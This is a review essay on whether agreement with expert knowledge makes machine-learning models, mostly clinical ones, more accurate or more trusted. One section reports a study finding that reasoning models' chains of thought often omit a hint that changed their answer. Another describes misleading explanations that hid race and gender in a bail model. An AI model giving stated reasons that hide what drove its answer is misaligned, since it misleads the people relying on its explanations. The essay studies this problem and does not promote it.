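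In *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization*, Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) add a gate inside the network that lets some parts of the image through more than others. They train the gate with boxes and use the Grad-CAM map only for evaluation. On photographs of birds, this raised a measure of how well the map located the bird from 0.584 to 0.715, with almost no change in accuracy. Training directly on a map raised the measure to 0.769 but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

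The improvement in their maps can't come from optimising the maps, so it is somewhat better evidence that the network has changed. But about a quarter of the improvement remained when the researchers swapped each box for one from another photograph, so, as with CREX, part of the agreement did not depend on correct annotations.

Annotations are expensive, so some researchers have replaced them. In *From Attribution to Action*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a second network to find the region that makes the classifier confident, then train the classifier so that its saliency maps match that region. They report that their method is more accurate on new kinds of images than six others. But the method can't establish credibility, because no expert is involved. If the word "portable" predicts the disease well, the second network may select that word as the region that matters.

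There is older evidence that a network's predictions can improve without a similar improvement in its attribution maps. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019) reports on several methods that used experts' masks to train networks to ignore distracting parts of an image. The methods improved accuracy when the test images differed from the training images, but this improvement was not strongly linked to how far the attributions had moved towards the regions the experts had marked.

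### Building the concepts into the model

Another approach changes the model so that some of the reasons for its predictions are visible again. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named, such as the colour of a bird's beak, and then predicts the species from those concepts alone. If the last step is linear, its weights correspond to concepts experts recognise, so the 2018 definition of credibility can apply to those weights.

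The drawback is that experts don't know every useful concept. Wang, Jabbour and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts*, mention a model that used a narrowed windpipe, known as a sabre-sheath trachea, to recognise flare-ups of chronic lung disease. The sign is relevant, but most clinicians asked for a list would leave it out. A concept credible model therefore has two channels, one for known concepts and one for anything else in the image:

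score = weights × known concepts + weights × other learned features

The aim is to exclude shortcuts, which are features that predict the outcome in the training data but not elsewhere. Suppose the outcome equals C + U, where C is a known concept and U is an unknown one, and a shortcut S always equals C in the training data. The researchers apply the EYE penalty to the two sets of weights. When features are identical, EYE gives all the weight to the known one, which here is C. Ridge regression would split the weight between C and S, and the model would fail when S no longer equalled C. EYE keeps U because the model can't predict well without it. A simpler version fits the known concepts first and uses the other channel only for the remaining error.

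To test this, the researchers added noise to photographs of 200 bird species so that the amount of noise was a clue to the species. They then measured accuracy with and without the clue.

| Model | Accuracy with the clue (%) | Accuracy without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 75.7 | 55.8 |
| Known concepts only | 71.6 | 72.8 |
| Both channels, no penalty | 76.0 | 69.7 |
| Both channels, fitted in two stages | 75.6 | 76.0 |
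| Both channels, EYE penalty | 76.0 | 75.2 |

The concept credible models, in the last two rows, kept their accuracy when the researchers removed the shortcut itself, so this result does not rely on any attribution being faithful.

It does assume that the shortcut doesn't affect the known concepts and that it adds nothing to the prediction once the model has them. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody can test either assumption without knowing the shortcut. When they deliberately violated both, their models still did better than the others unless the concepts were badly corrupted.

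The word "concept" can also be used loosely. In a test on chest X-rays, the known concepts for predicting fluid in the lungs were 2,048 numbers from inside a network trained to detect enlarged hearts. Doctors had reason to think the two conditions were related, but no doctor could have read or approved the numbers one by one. This model may resist shortcuts, but it is hard to call credible in the 2018 sense, where experts could read and approve each known feature.

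Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, tested EYE and several other penalties on synthetic data with two known concepts, two unknown ones and a shortcut. All the penalties worked in a linear model when the shortcut was correlated only with the known concepts. When it was also correlated with the unknown ones, EYE, LASSO and ridge failed and even increased the model's reliance on the shortcut. This is roughly what the assumptions imply, since a shortcut that carries information about an unknown concept is no longer redundant. One penalty succeeded because the researchers had specified in advance that the shortcut had almost no effect on the outcome.

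They also applied the penalties to the first layer of a small neural network, where the methods failed even in the easy case. One possible reason is that a network can halve a weight in that layer and double the weight that follows it, which lowers the penalty without changing any prediction. A linear model can't do this because it has no later layer.

A concept may also encode information that its name doesn't describe. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe how a model can predict better if its last step learns from the predicted probabilities of the concepts instead of their true values, but this corrupts the concepts. For instance, a "beak colour" of 0.83 instead of 0.81 might encode something about the background. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from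 a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, found that such models can be accurate with poor concepts even when people fix the last step in advance, and that the usual remedies often fail. According to *Debugging Concept Bottlenecks through Intervention*, deleting a bad concept may not remove the shortcut either if the part of the network that detects concepts is incomplete or mixes them together.

*Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) defines an explanation as aligned if the model computes its prediction from the attributions by a simple function, and if the features they refer to are fully interpretable. A linear model of fully interpretable features meets both conditions. The last step of a concept bottleneck may meet the first, but if the concept "beak colour" also carries information about the background, that concept isn't fully interpretable. Jacovi and Goldberg accordingly treat "inherently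 interpretable" as a claim that researchers must test like any other.

### When the explanation is a paragraph

A language model can write out its reasons. A doctor who asks which antibiotic to prescribe may get a paragraph about the patient's allergy and kidney function, followed by a recommended drug. The paragraph replaces the highlighted features, and the doctor can easily judge its plausibility by comparing it directly with medical knowledge. But the model's choice may still have depended on something the paragraph leaves out.

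Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. They used six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, or the answer hidden in the prompt's formatting. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned using the hint. They corrected for switches that would have happened by chance.

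Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent, so in most cases the stated reasoning omitted what had changed the answer. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

One strength of the design is that the researchers added the hint themselves and saw the answer change, so they knew one thing the answer depended on without having to trust any explanation. But the hints were artificial, and a model can often answer a multiple-choice question without working through it in writing. Omissions may be rarer when the task is so hard that the model needs the written steps. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may have different rates.

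Barbiero and colleagues used a very different method and found, consistent with this, that Qwen2.5's prediction was largely independent of small changes to its written reasoning. A chain of thought can still be useful despite both findings, because any mention of a hint is a helpful warning. But when a chain of thought doesn't mention a rejected feature, that is much weaker evidence that the model ignored the feature.

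Developers could easily train a language model to give reasons that experts accept by rewarding explanations that resemble those of good doctors. This would have the same weakness as training on saliency maps. The reward depends on the written explanation, so training could improve the explanation without changing how the model chooses the drug.

### Known features of an open-ended task

The simplest extension would call a language model credible if experts accept its stated reasons, but this measures only plausibility. A better version would measure whether the answer itself depends on what experts accept. For the antibiotic question, experts could list facts that should be able to change the answer, such as an allergy, and others that should not, such as the patient's name or the order in which the doctor mentions the drugs. Researchers could then change these one at a time and count how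 often the answer changes, without needing to read the model's reasoning.

This would work for a narrow question with a short list of answers. Experts could also specify the direction in which an answer should change, which the 2018 definition ignores. For example, worse kidney function should usually lower the dose of a drug that the kidneys remove, so a model that raised the dose would fail.

The lists get harder to write as the task gets broader. For the linear model of hospital infections, specialists needed to identify the 264 known features only once, because the same list applied to every patient. For X-rays, a position in the image has no fixed meaning, so radiologists had to draw boxes on each one. For film reviews, annotators had to highlight words in each text, though the question was the same for every review.

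With a general-purpose language model, the words that should matter also depend on the request. The patient's name is irrelevant to choosing an antibiotic but essential for writing a referral letter. To say which words should matter, an expert would have to work out most of a good answer to each new request. Many of the relevant facts aren't in the prompt either. The model may have learned a drug's side effects during training, and highlighting words in the prompt can't show whether it used them.

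People can also reach the same answer for different good reasons. Two doctors could recommend the same treatment, one because of a clinical trial and the other because of how the drug works, and each might consider the other's reason sound but secondary. A list based on one doctor's reasons would penalize a model for using the other's, while a list of every acceptable reason would have no clear end.

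Experts can write a partial list of things that should not affect a general-purpose model's answer, but each has exceptions. For example, a hint that a professor favours option A should not change the answer to a chemistry question, but it should change the answer to a question about what the professor thinks. Passing tests based on this list would show that a model ignores certain features in certain situations. This is much narrower than the 2018 definition, which covers the whole model.

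## Does agreement with experts make a model more likely to be right?

A hospital choosing a model for future patients may find two that predict equally well for past patients but rely on different features. If experts accept the features of only one, that may be a reason to expect it to do better, but only if the experts know something that the test scores don't already reflect.

### Many models with the same score

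D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. A hospital can't use test accuracy to choose between these models, so which one it gets depends on arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that training starts from.

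The simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate this difference, but not β and D separately. A growth rate of 0.2 a day fits both β = 0.3 with ten infectious days and β = 1.2 with one infectious day. In the standard model, about 30 per cent of the population would be infected at the peak in the first case, and only 1.5 per cent in the second. More precise counts from the same weeks would hardly help to distinguish the two cases, but a doctor who knows how long patients stay infectious could do so.

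The same problem occurs with real data. D'Amour and colleagues predicted pressure inside the eye from genetic data in the UK Biobank, a large health database. Many genetic variants are nearly interchangeable as features, so the researchers grouped them into clusters and built 1,000 linear models, each using a different choice of one variant per cluster. The models were about equally accurate on British people. Their accuracy varied much more on people classed as non-British, and a model's rank in the first group barely predicted its rank in the second. The rank correlation was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order in both groups.

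They also trained 15 neural networks to predict kidney injury from the records of American veterans. The networks' scores on the main accuracy measure ranged only from 34.6 to 36.6. The researchers then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. The scores fell and spread out, and two networks that differed only in their random starting point were affected very differently. The time of a blood test depends more on hospital routine than on the kidneys, so a doctor would have reason to prefer the network that relied on it less. In a preliminary test, a network trained without the time of day was just as accurate on ordinary test data.

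These results show that choosing between models requires some criterion besides test accuracy. They don't show that experts would choose well, because the researchers didn't ask experts to rank the models. Experts might not have helped much with the eye-pressure models, since it is hard to tell which variant in a cluster is the cause.

### Marks of the hospital

The usual argument for using features that experts accept is that a cause of disease works in much the same way everywhere, while a stand-in for it depends on local habits. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that outperformed radiologists at detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. A later study found that the network based some predictions on marks in the image that identified hospitals where pneumonia was more common, and that it sometimes ignored visible disease. Accuracy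 also fell when researchers trained a model at one hospital and used it at another. A radiologist who knew about the marks could have predicted the drop without any new data.

D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink reflected a doctor's judgement, which may have used information missing from the photograph, so the most accurate model on the training data has to use it. This problem differs from underspecification because the bad model, which uses the ink, fits the training data better than one that ignores it, whereas good and bad eye-pressure models fit the British data about equally well.

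Using features that experts accept doesn't protect a model from every change in the data. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. The networks differed only in the random starting point of their final training, but their AUCs varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the ordinary test set. The networks may all have relied on the right parts of the retina and still processed the new camera's images differently. Many accepted risk factors are themselves only associations from earlier studies, which can also depend on local practice.

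### Expert opinion as a prior

A prior is what someone believes before seeing the data. Bayes' rule shows how the data should change it:

odds after the data = odds before the data × likelihood ratio

Suppose experts give odds of 20 to 1 that a known feature, rather than an unfamiliar one, drives some outcome. They are wrong, because the outcome is the unfamiliar feature plus random noise that varies as much as the feature does. Each case multiplies their odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the data are under the experts' explanation than under the other. If the two features have the same spread and a correlation of r, each case lowers the natural logarithm of the odds by 1 − r on average. It therefore takes about ln(20) / (1 − r) cases to bring the odds down to even.

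| Correlation between the features | Cases until the odds are even | Cases until they are 20 to 1 against the experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.95 | 60 | 120 |
| 0.999 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 | Never | Never |

The table also shows that a correct prior from experts is as useful as data on 3,000 patients when the correlation is 0.999, but only as useful as data on six when it is 0.5. A prior therefore helps most when data are scarce or features are strongly correlated, and it stops mattering once there are enough cases to tell the features apart. If two features always matched in the old data and a change in hospital practice then separates them, no number of old records can show which one to keep.

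Data can also be plentiful overall but missing for the cases that matter. *Incorporating Experts' Judgment into Machine Learning Models* (Park, Megahed and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that predicted whether a company would win a contract at a given price. It was over 90 per cent accurate on held-out deals. But at prices higher than those in the training data, its predicted chance of winning moved almost at random or rose with the price, which no experienced salesperson would believe. The paper's method estimates how well the training data represent a new case, and gives more weight to expert judgement when they represent it poorly. This is sensible, but the researchers scored the method partly on how closely it matched the experts' judgement, so a good score is weak evidence that the experts were right.

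### What fifteen clinicians noticed

Gennatas and colleagues tested whether expert opinion improves predictions. Using records of 24,508 intensive-care patients from a Boston hospital, they derived 126 if-then rules for predicting death. Fifteen clinicians judged whether the patients covered by each rule were at higher or lower risk than patients in general, without seeing how many had died. The researchers ranked the rules once by the clinicians' ratings and once by the actual death rates, then examined the rules whose two ranks differed most.

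The rankings mostly agreed, but some of the disagreements exposed faults in the data. One involved a coma scale on which the lowest score normally means a patient is deeply unresponsive. Clinicians thought patients with this score were in more danger than the records suggested. The database also gave the lowest score to patients on breathing tubes, because staff couldn't assess their responses. About 19 per cent of patients with tubes died, compared with 28 per cent of those who had low scores and no tube.

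The other fault involved a measure of blood oxygen for which a high value is normally a good sign. For the 54 per cent of patients with no measurement, the dataset contained the average value instead. Nearly all of these patients had no breathing tube, while most patients with a real measurement had one. A value just above the average therefore meant that staff had taken a measurement, and so that the patient was more likely to have a tube. Among patients with such values, 13 per cent of those with tubes died, compared with 4.6 per cent of those without.

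This oxygen measure was the most important feature both in a model trained to predict deaths and in one trained to predict the clinicians' ratings. But the first model used it largely as a sign of a breathing tube, while the clinicians were thinking about the lungs. Anyone checking that model against a list of accepted features would have approved it without seeing this difference. A model and experts can therefore rely on the same features for different reasons.

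Gennatas and colleagues then removed the rules on which the clinicians and the data disagreed most. The AUC fell on held-out patients from the original data, but rose on the same patients after the database's managers had recoded some variables, and on new patients treated from 2008 to 2012. However, keeping only the 53 rules with the closest agreement made the predictions worse. The filtered models also needed only about 400 training patients to reach their best accuracy, compared with about 800 for models with all the rules. The figure of 400 slightly understates how much data the method needs, since the rules themselves came from a much larger sample.

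The experts' opinions therefore helped only when the data changed, as the argument for a prior would suggest. This makes it hard to decide how much weight to give them. Researchers usually choose such a weight by testing several values on held-out patients from the same source. Gennatas and colleagues point out that, with enough data, researchers who did this would give the experts no weight, because the held-out patients share the same misleading correlations. Choosing well requires data from another period or, ideally, another hospital, but all of their data came from one hospital.

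### Smaller gains elsewhere

Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025) used the same approach in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* to predict when children in intensive care could come off a breathing tube. Twenty-five clinicians rated 46 rules. Removing the three most disputed rules lowered the AUC from 0.817 to 0.814 in the original unit and raised it from 0.791 to 0.799 in a second unit at the same medical centre. The increase was statistically significant, but the researchers thought it unlikely to matter clinically. They acknowledged that their model mainly predicted when clinicians chose to remove the tube, so the experts may partly have been predicting their colleagues' behaviour.

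It is hard to tell whether the clinicians or the model was right about the most disputed rule. The clinicians thought that the patients it covered had a good chance of coming off the tube, but none in the training data came off it successfully. The success rate was 20 per cent in the first unit's test data and 40 per cent in the second unit, so the training data understated their chances. But the researchers suspect that the clinicians misunderstood the rule, which described patients only 12 hours after they went on the tube.

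Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), a hospital team in Guangzhou, reported a larger gain with an alarm for failing circulation or breathing in *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*. They started with 389 rules taken from a model. Expert review and retraining reduced these to 180 and raised the F1 score from 0.52 to 0.56 on the hospital's own patients. On American patients, the final system scored 0.53, while the original model scored 0.46 or 0.48 at the better two of its three alarm thresholds. This second comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the experts, because it is with the original model and not with the 389 rules before the review.

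### Pain that the accepted grade missed

Experts can also agree on a measure that leaves something out. Doctors usually judge knee arthritis by the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which HealthITAnalytics' *Deep Learning Approach May Reduce Knee Pain Disparities* describes as a decades-old method developed in white British populations. Black patients tend to report more pain than white patients whose X-rays get the same grade. One possible explanation was that the extra pain came from something outside the knee, such as stress.

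Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Reducing Unexplained Pain Disparities in Underserved Populations*, trained a neural network to predict the pain patients reported instead of a radiologist's grade. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, a review, reports that they trained it on X-rays from 2,877 people and tested it on 1,295 others. They then measured the difference in pain between racial groups that remained after adjusting for severity, first with the radiologists' measures and then with the network's predictions.

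Suppose one group reports 10 points more pain than another on average, but only 9 points more when we compare people with the same grade. The grade then accounts for 1 point of the gap. In the study, the network's predictions accounted for about five times as much of the racial gap as the accepted measures did, with a plausible range of roughly 3 to 12 times. According to *Assessing Pain Research*, another review, the network also predicted patients' pain 61 per cent better than traditional measures did. Pierson and colleagues concluded that much of the unexplained pain comes from something inside the knee that the accepted measures miss.

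If the researchers had trained the network only to reproduce the radiologists' grades, it could hardly have found this, because any departure from the grades would have counted as an error. The main argument against rewarding agreement is that a model trained to match experts can't correct them. The network also learned to predict 19 features that radiologists look for, but this expert knowledge didn't prevent the discovery, perhaps because the network's main target was the patients' own reports, which were independent of the experts.

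The study also weakens the claim that accepted knowledge holds up when conditions change. Pierson and colleagues attribute the network's success to the racial and economic diversity of the patients it was trained on, while the accepted grade came from a narrower group. Like a model, expert knowledge comes from particular patients and may therefore transfer badly to others.

### When can data correct the experts?

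Wang and colleagues anticipated that experts might be wrong, so they argued that a model should agree with accepted knowledge only if the data support it. This rule can correct experts' mistakes when the data are sufficient to distinguish an accepted feature from an unfamiliar one. If the two have a correlation of 0.5, even a small study should show which one matters.

When features are nearly identical, the data can't correct a mistake in the experts' list. Wang and colleagues designed the EYE penalty for these cases, so the list has the most influence where its mistakes are hardest to correct from the data. Their main simulation of expert error didn't include wrong choices between nearly identical features.

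This kind of mistake does no harm at first, because either feature gives almost the same predictions. It can do harm later if a change in practice means the two features no longer occur together, or if a doctor treats the accepted risk factor when the unfamiliar one is the cause. A reader might also take the model's weights as new evidence for the accepted factor, even though the penalty made the model favor it.

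EYE's influence can also fade more slowly than an ordinary prior's as cases accumulate. Wang and colleagues multiply the penalty by the number of cases, so it stays equally strong relative to the loss unless someone lowers λ. Their preference for sparse models would, if anything, lead them to choose a higher λ.

Test results can also favor a model that experts are right to reject. A skin-cancer model that ignored the surgeons' ink would probably do worse on test photographs from the same clinics, so it might fail Wang's performance condition even though it would be the better model for photographs without ink. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia records raises the same problem, because it helped to predict deaths under usual care.

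Wang and colleagues suggest that credible models may last longer because correlations "can be fragile and break over time". Their results don't show this. When they tested EYE on predicting hospital infections in a later year, its AUC was slightly below the best. Perhaps too little had changed at the hospital for any advantage to appear.

### Inspecting or selecting

The strength of agreement as evidence also depends on whether the model was trained to agree. Suppose that 80 per cent of reliable models and 40 per cent of unreliable ones rely mainly on features experts accept when trained without an experts' list. Finding that such a model relies mainly on those features doubles the odds that it is reliable. If developers instead train every model to match the list, perhaps 98 per cent of reliable models and 95 per cent of unreliable ones will match it, so a match raises the odds by only about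 3 per cent. Training with a good list may still make reliable models more common, but a model's agreement with the list is then little evidence that it is reliable.

Disagreement is more useful as a reason to inspect a model, because either side can be wrong. Gennatas and colleagues examined the 12 most disputed rules. They attributed three of the disagreements to faults in the data and six to the clinicians, who had overestimated the danger of old age and underestimated that of high urea nitrogen or bilirubin. Published studies had already linked both blood measures to a higher risk of death. Automatic filtering removes all of these rules, whoever was right. It improved predictions for later patients overall, but keeping the six sound rules might have improved them further.

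Automatic selection also works poorly when experts share a mistake. Gennatas and colleagues proposed penalising a disputed rule more heavily when the clinicians agree, since agreement suggests confidence. Digitale and colleagues, who used the same kind of weighting, warn that it doesn't help if the experts have a common bias. A mistake distorts the model more when more of the experts share it.

Another option is to let experts make the final choice. *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients* (2024) describes a system in which medical experts design the alarm rules, and the computer uses past emergencies to suggest rules they might have missed. The experts can reject a rule that seems to depend on a quirk of the data, or learn from one that surprises them. This takes more of their time than a penalty does, and it is practical only if the model is made of parts people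 can read.

Inspection can also miss errors that the experts share with the model, because a model that repeats their mistake gives them no reason to look closer. A network that reproduced the accepted knee grades perfectly, including any mistakes in them, would have passed inspection.

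## Do people trust a model more when its reasons match their own?

Agreement with experts could make a model more useful even if it is weak evidence that the model is right, because a hospital gains nothing from a model its doctors ignore. Wang and colleagues expected practitioners to be slower to trust and adopt a model that conflicts with what they know, but didn't test this. Other researchers had begun testing it two decades earlier.

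### Rules for spotting dementia

Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (2001), in *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts*, had a program learn if-then rules for two medical problems, including screening for dementia. They ran it with and without monotonicity constraints, which stopped a rule from treating a bad sign as a good one. On average, medical experts said they would be more willing to use the constrained rules, which were at least as accurate as the others.

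*Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases* (Pazzani, Mani and Shankle, 1997) reports an earlier version of the experiment, which used dementia patients' age, sex, education and answers to two standard tests of memory and thinking. One list of rules learned without constraints classed patients as normal if they had more than five years of education and knew neither the date nor the name of a nearby street. On average, about two of the four or five conditions in such a list treated a sign of impairment as evidence that the patient was normal, or the reverse. Excluding such conditions did not reduce accuracy, which was 90.6 per cent without the constraints and 90.7 per cent with them.

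Two neurologists rated 32 lists, half of each kind, from 0 to 10 for how willing they would be to follow them.

| Average rating | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Neurologist who worked on the project | 3.25 | 5.56 |
| Neurologist with no connection to it | 0.25 | 2.38 |

The first neurologist knew what the researchers hoped to find, but the second did not and showed almost the same preference. Both neurologists' ratings correlated more strongly with the number of wrong-way conditions (0.43 for one and 0.62 for the other) than with the length of the list (0.28 at most).

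The experiment had only two raters, and a score of 2.38 out of 10 is still close to a refusal. It also tested the direction of each effect more than the choice of features. Both kinds of list drew on the same test questions, so they might have been equally credible under a definition like Wang's, which ignores direction.

### Cats, dogs and patches of fur

In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) asked 60 students to review 40 pictures of cats and dogs, with labels supposedly from an image classifier. There was no real classifier, so the researchers could set its accuracy at either 95 or 70 per cent. Some students saw only the labels. Others also saw highlights, either on telling features such as ears and snouts or on the background and nondescript patches of fur. The students then predicted whether the system would classify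 each of 50 new pictures correctly, and estimated its overall accuracy.

Students who had seen the odd highlights expected significantly more errors on the new pictures than either of the other groups did, although the system's record was the same. They also gave significantly lower direct estimates of its accuracy than students who had seen no highlights. So highlights that conflicted with the students' own reasons reduced their trust, but sensible highlights did not increase it compared with showing none.

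The distrust may have been reasonable, since a model that recognises dogs by the grass behind them may well fail on pictures taken indoors. But Nourani and colleagues point out that odd highlights could also accurately show what a model uses, in which case people might underrate a model that works. The task, telling cats from dogs, was also so easy that the students could check every label themselves, which a doctor with a difficult patient cannot do.

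### One bail model, four descriptions

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) set out to exploit people's preferences about which features a model uses. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should and shouldn't use to predict whether the defendant would flee or reoffend on bail. The students most wanted it to use previous jail time and failures to appear in court, and to leave out race and gender. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the favoured features.

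They also produced three sets of if-then rules that imitated this model. All three matched at least 97 per cent of its predictions, including the two that left out race and gender. Forty-one of the students saw either the model or one of the imitations, described as an explanation of an unseen model. Each then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Share who would trust the model |
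|---|---|
| The model itself, with race and gender but neither favoured feature | 9.1% |
| An imitation with race, gender and both favoured features | 10% |
| An imitation with none of the four | 70% |
| An imitation with only the two favoured features | 88% |

The underlying model was the same in every case, and the researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed only correlations. The groups were tiny, and the percentages correspond to one student in 11, one in 10, seven in 10 and apparently eight in nine. That is enough to show that hiding race and gender had a large effect, but the difference between the last two groups could easily be due to chance.

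As with the cats and dogs, objectionable reasons reduced trust more clearly than acceptable ones raised it. When the favoured features appeared alongside race and gender, almost nobody trusted the model. A list of features that should not matter may therefore be more useful for winning acceptance than the list of known features in the 2018 definition.

The participants were students rather than judges, and their answers did not affect whether anyone went to jail. Their judgments were also the researchers' only standard for whether the model deserved trust. Lakkaraju and Bastani called it untrustworthy because students who saw the whole model rejected it, although it was right on about 83 per cent of test cases.

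### Heatmaps in the wrong place

A much larger experiment, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, tested practising clinicians. Sarah Jabbour led it at the University of Michigan, and Jenna Wiens, who also co-wrote the 2018 paper on credibility, was a senior author.

Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a study in which 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' acute respiratory failure. They assessed two patients without a model and six more with a model's predictions. For three of those six, the researchers used deliberately biased models. One, for example, rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap showing which parts of the chest X-ray influenced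 each prediction.

Working alone, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives these figures for their accuracy with a model:

| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

For patients over 80, the heatmaps highlighted areas of low bone density, which is a sign of age and irrelevant to pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had meant the bias to be obvious and had expected clinicians to notice it and stop relying on the predictions. But with the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps were only about two percentage points more accurate than those who didn't, and the difference was not statistically significant. The plausible range ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the heatmaps may have helped a little,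 but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without a model.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that practitioners reject models whose reasons conflict with their knowledge, because the clinicians followed biased models whose predictions were based on bad medical reasons. Bad reasons were easier to recognise in the bail study, though. A law student only had to read the word "race", whereas a clinician had to work out from a coloured patch over some bones that the model was responding to age. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating, and AuntMinnie reports that two-thirds of the participants had not known that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. The tasks also differed, since the law students were judging a model, while the clinicians were trying to diagnose a patient and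 may have paid little attention to how the model worked.

The clinicians took part through a web survey and were younger than average, so clinicians on a ward might behave differently. According to an editorial published with the study, time pressure would probably make such errors worse.

Heatmaps don't seem to add much to a good model either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time working alone, 87.7 per cent with a model's predictions and 88.5 per cent when they also had saliency maps. The last increase was not statistically significant.

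### When is trust warranted?

In 2021, Alon Jacovi and others distinguished warranted trust, which is caused by the model's actual reliability, from trust in general. If people's trust is warranted, it should fall when the model becomes less reliable. In the bail study, trust ranged from 9 to 88 per cent while the model stayed the same, so its reliability did not cause these differences.

Raising trust may even make decisions worse. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) tested 28 healthcare professionals on breast cancer diagnosis. When the system displayed high confidence, the participants trusted it more, relied on it too much and became less accurate. When it displayed low confidence, they agreed with it less and took longer. Measuring only trust would have made high confidence scores look like an improvement.

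A better measure is the gap between how often people follow correct advice and how often they follow incorrect advice. Someone who follows 90 per cent of the correct advice and 85 per cent of the incorrect advice trusts the model a lot but can hardly tell when it is right. The two mistakes, following incorrect advice and ignoring correct advice, are close to what Fogg and Tseng called gullibility and incredulity errors.

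Two recent studies allow this comparison. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) counted how often people switched to an AI's suggestion after first choosing a different answer. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) asked physicians to rank AI outputs by how much they would rely on them, and treated a first-place ranking as trust. It compared an AI agent with a non-agentic reasoning model.

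| Who was judging | Trusted the AI when it was right | Trusted the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People with experience of AI | 47.1% | 32.3% |
| People without experience of AI | 51.0% | 40.2% |
| Physicians judging the agent | 95.4% | 23.9% |
| Physicians judging the reasoning model | 47.1% | 27.4% |

Everyone did better than chance, but in three of the four rows the gap was 20 points or less. The physicians were much better at judging the agent. Their figures are hard to compare with the others, though. An output could rank first merely by being better than the alternatives, so a physician who ranked a wrong answer first might not have acted on it.

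### Never surprised

People may also accept a model's reasons because they already believed its conclusion. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour an existing belief, usually without intending to. *What's the Difference?* (2026) explains how this bias could affect people who use AI to diagnose themselves. They may become more confident when the advice matches their first guess, even if other diagnoses remain plausible, and may dismiss advice that contradicts that guess.

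Clinicians seem to judge AI in a similar way. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, clinicians continually compared the system with their own judgement and said it would have to earn their trust by showing it agreed with clinical reasoning. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a review, reports that doctors were comfortable with a psychiatric tool partly because, as one put it, they were "never surprised" by its recommendations.

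If a model never surprises its users, they can't use it to catch their own mistakes. Suppose a doctor choosing between two diagnoses is right 80 per cent of the time, and a model is right 90 per cent of the time. The first column below shows how the cases divide if their mistakes are unrelated. The second is for an equally accurate model that shares more of the doctor's mistakes, perhaps because its developers trained it to reason as doctors do.

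| | Unrelated mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 72% | 78% |
| Only the model is right | 18% | 12% |
| Only the doctor is right | 8% | 2% |
| Both are wrong | 2% | 8% |

A doctor who accepts the model's advice only when it matches their own first diagnosis will be right 80 per cent of the time with either model, the same as without one. The doctor may still feel more confident when the model agrees. This is reasonable if their mistakes are unrelated, as with the first model, because they are then right in 97 per cent of the cases on which they agree. With the second model, which shares some of the doctor's mistakes, this falls to 91 per cent. A doctor who always knew which to believe when they disagreed would be right 98 per cent of the time with the first model but only 92 per cent with the second. The second model would agree with the doctor more often and might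 well be more popular, but it could correct fewer of the doctor's mistakes.

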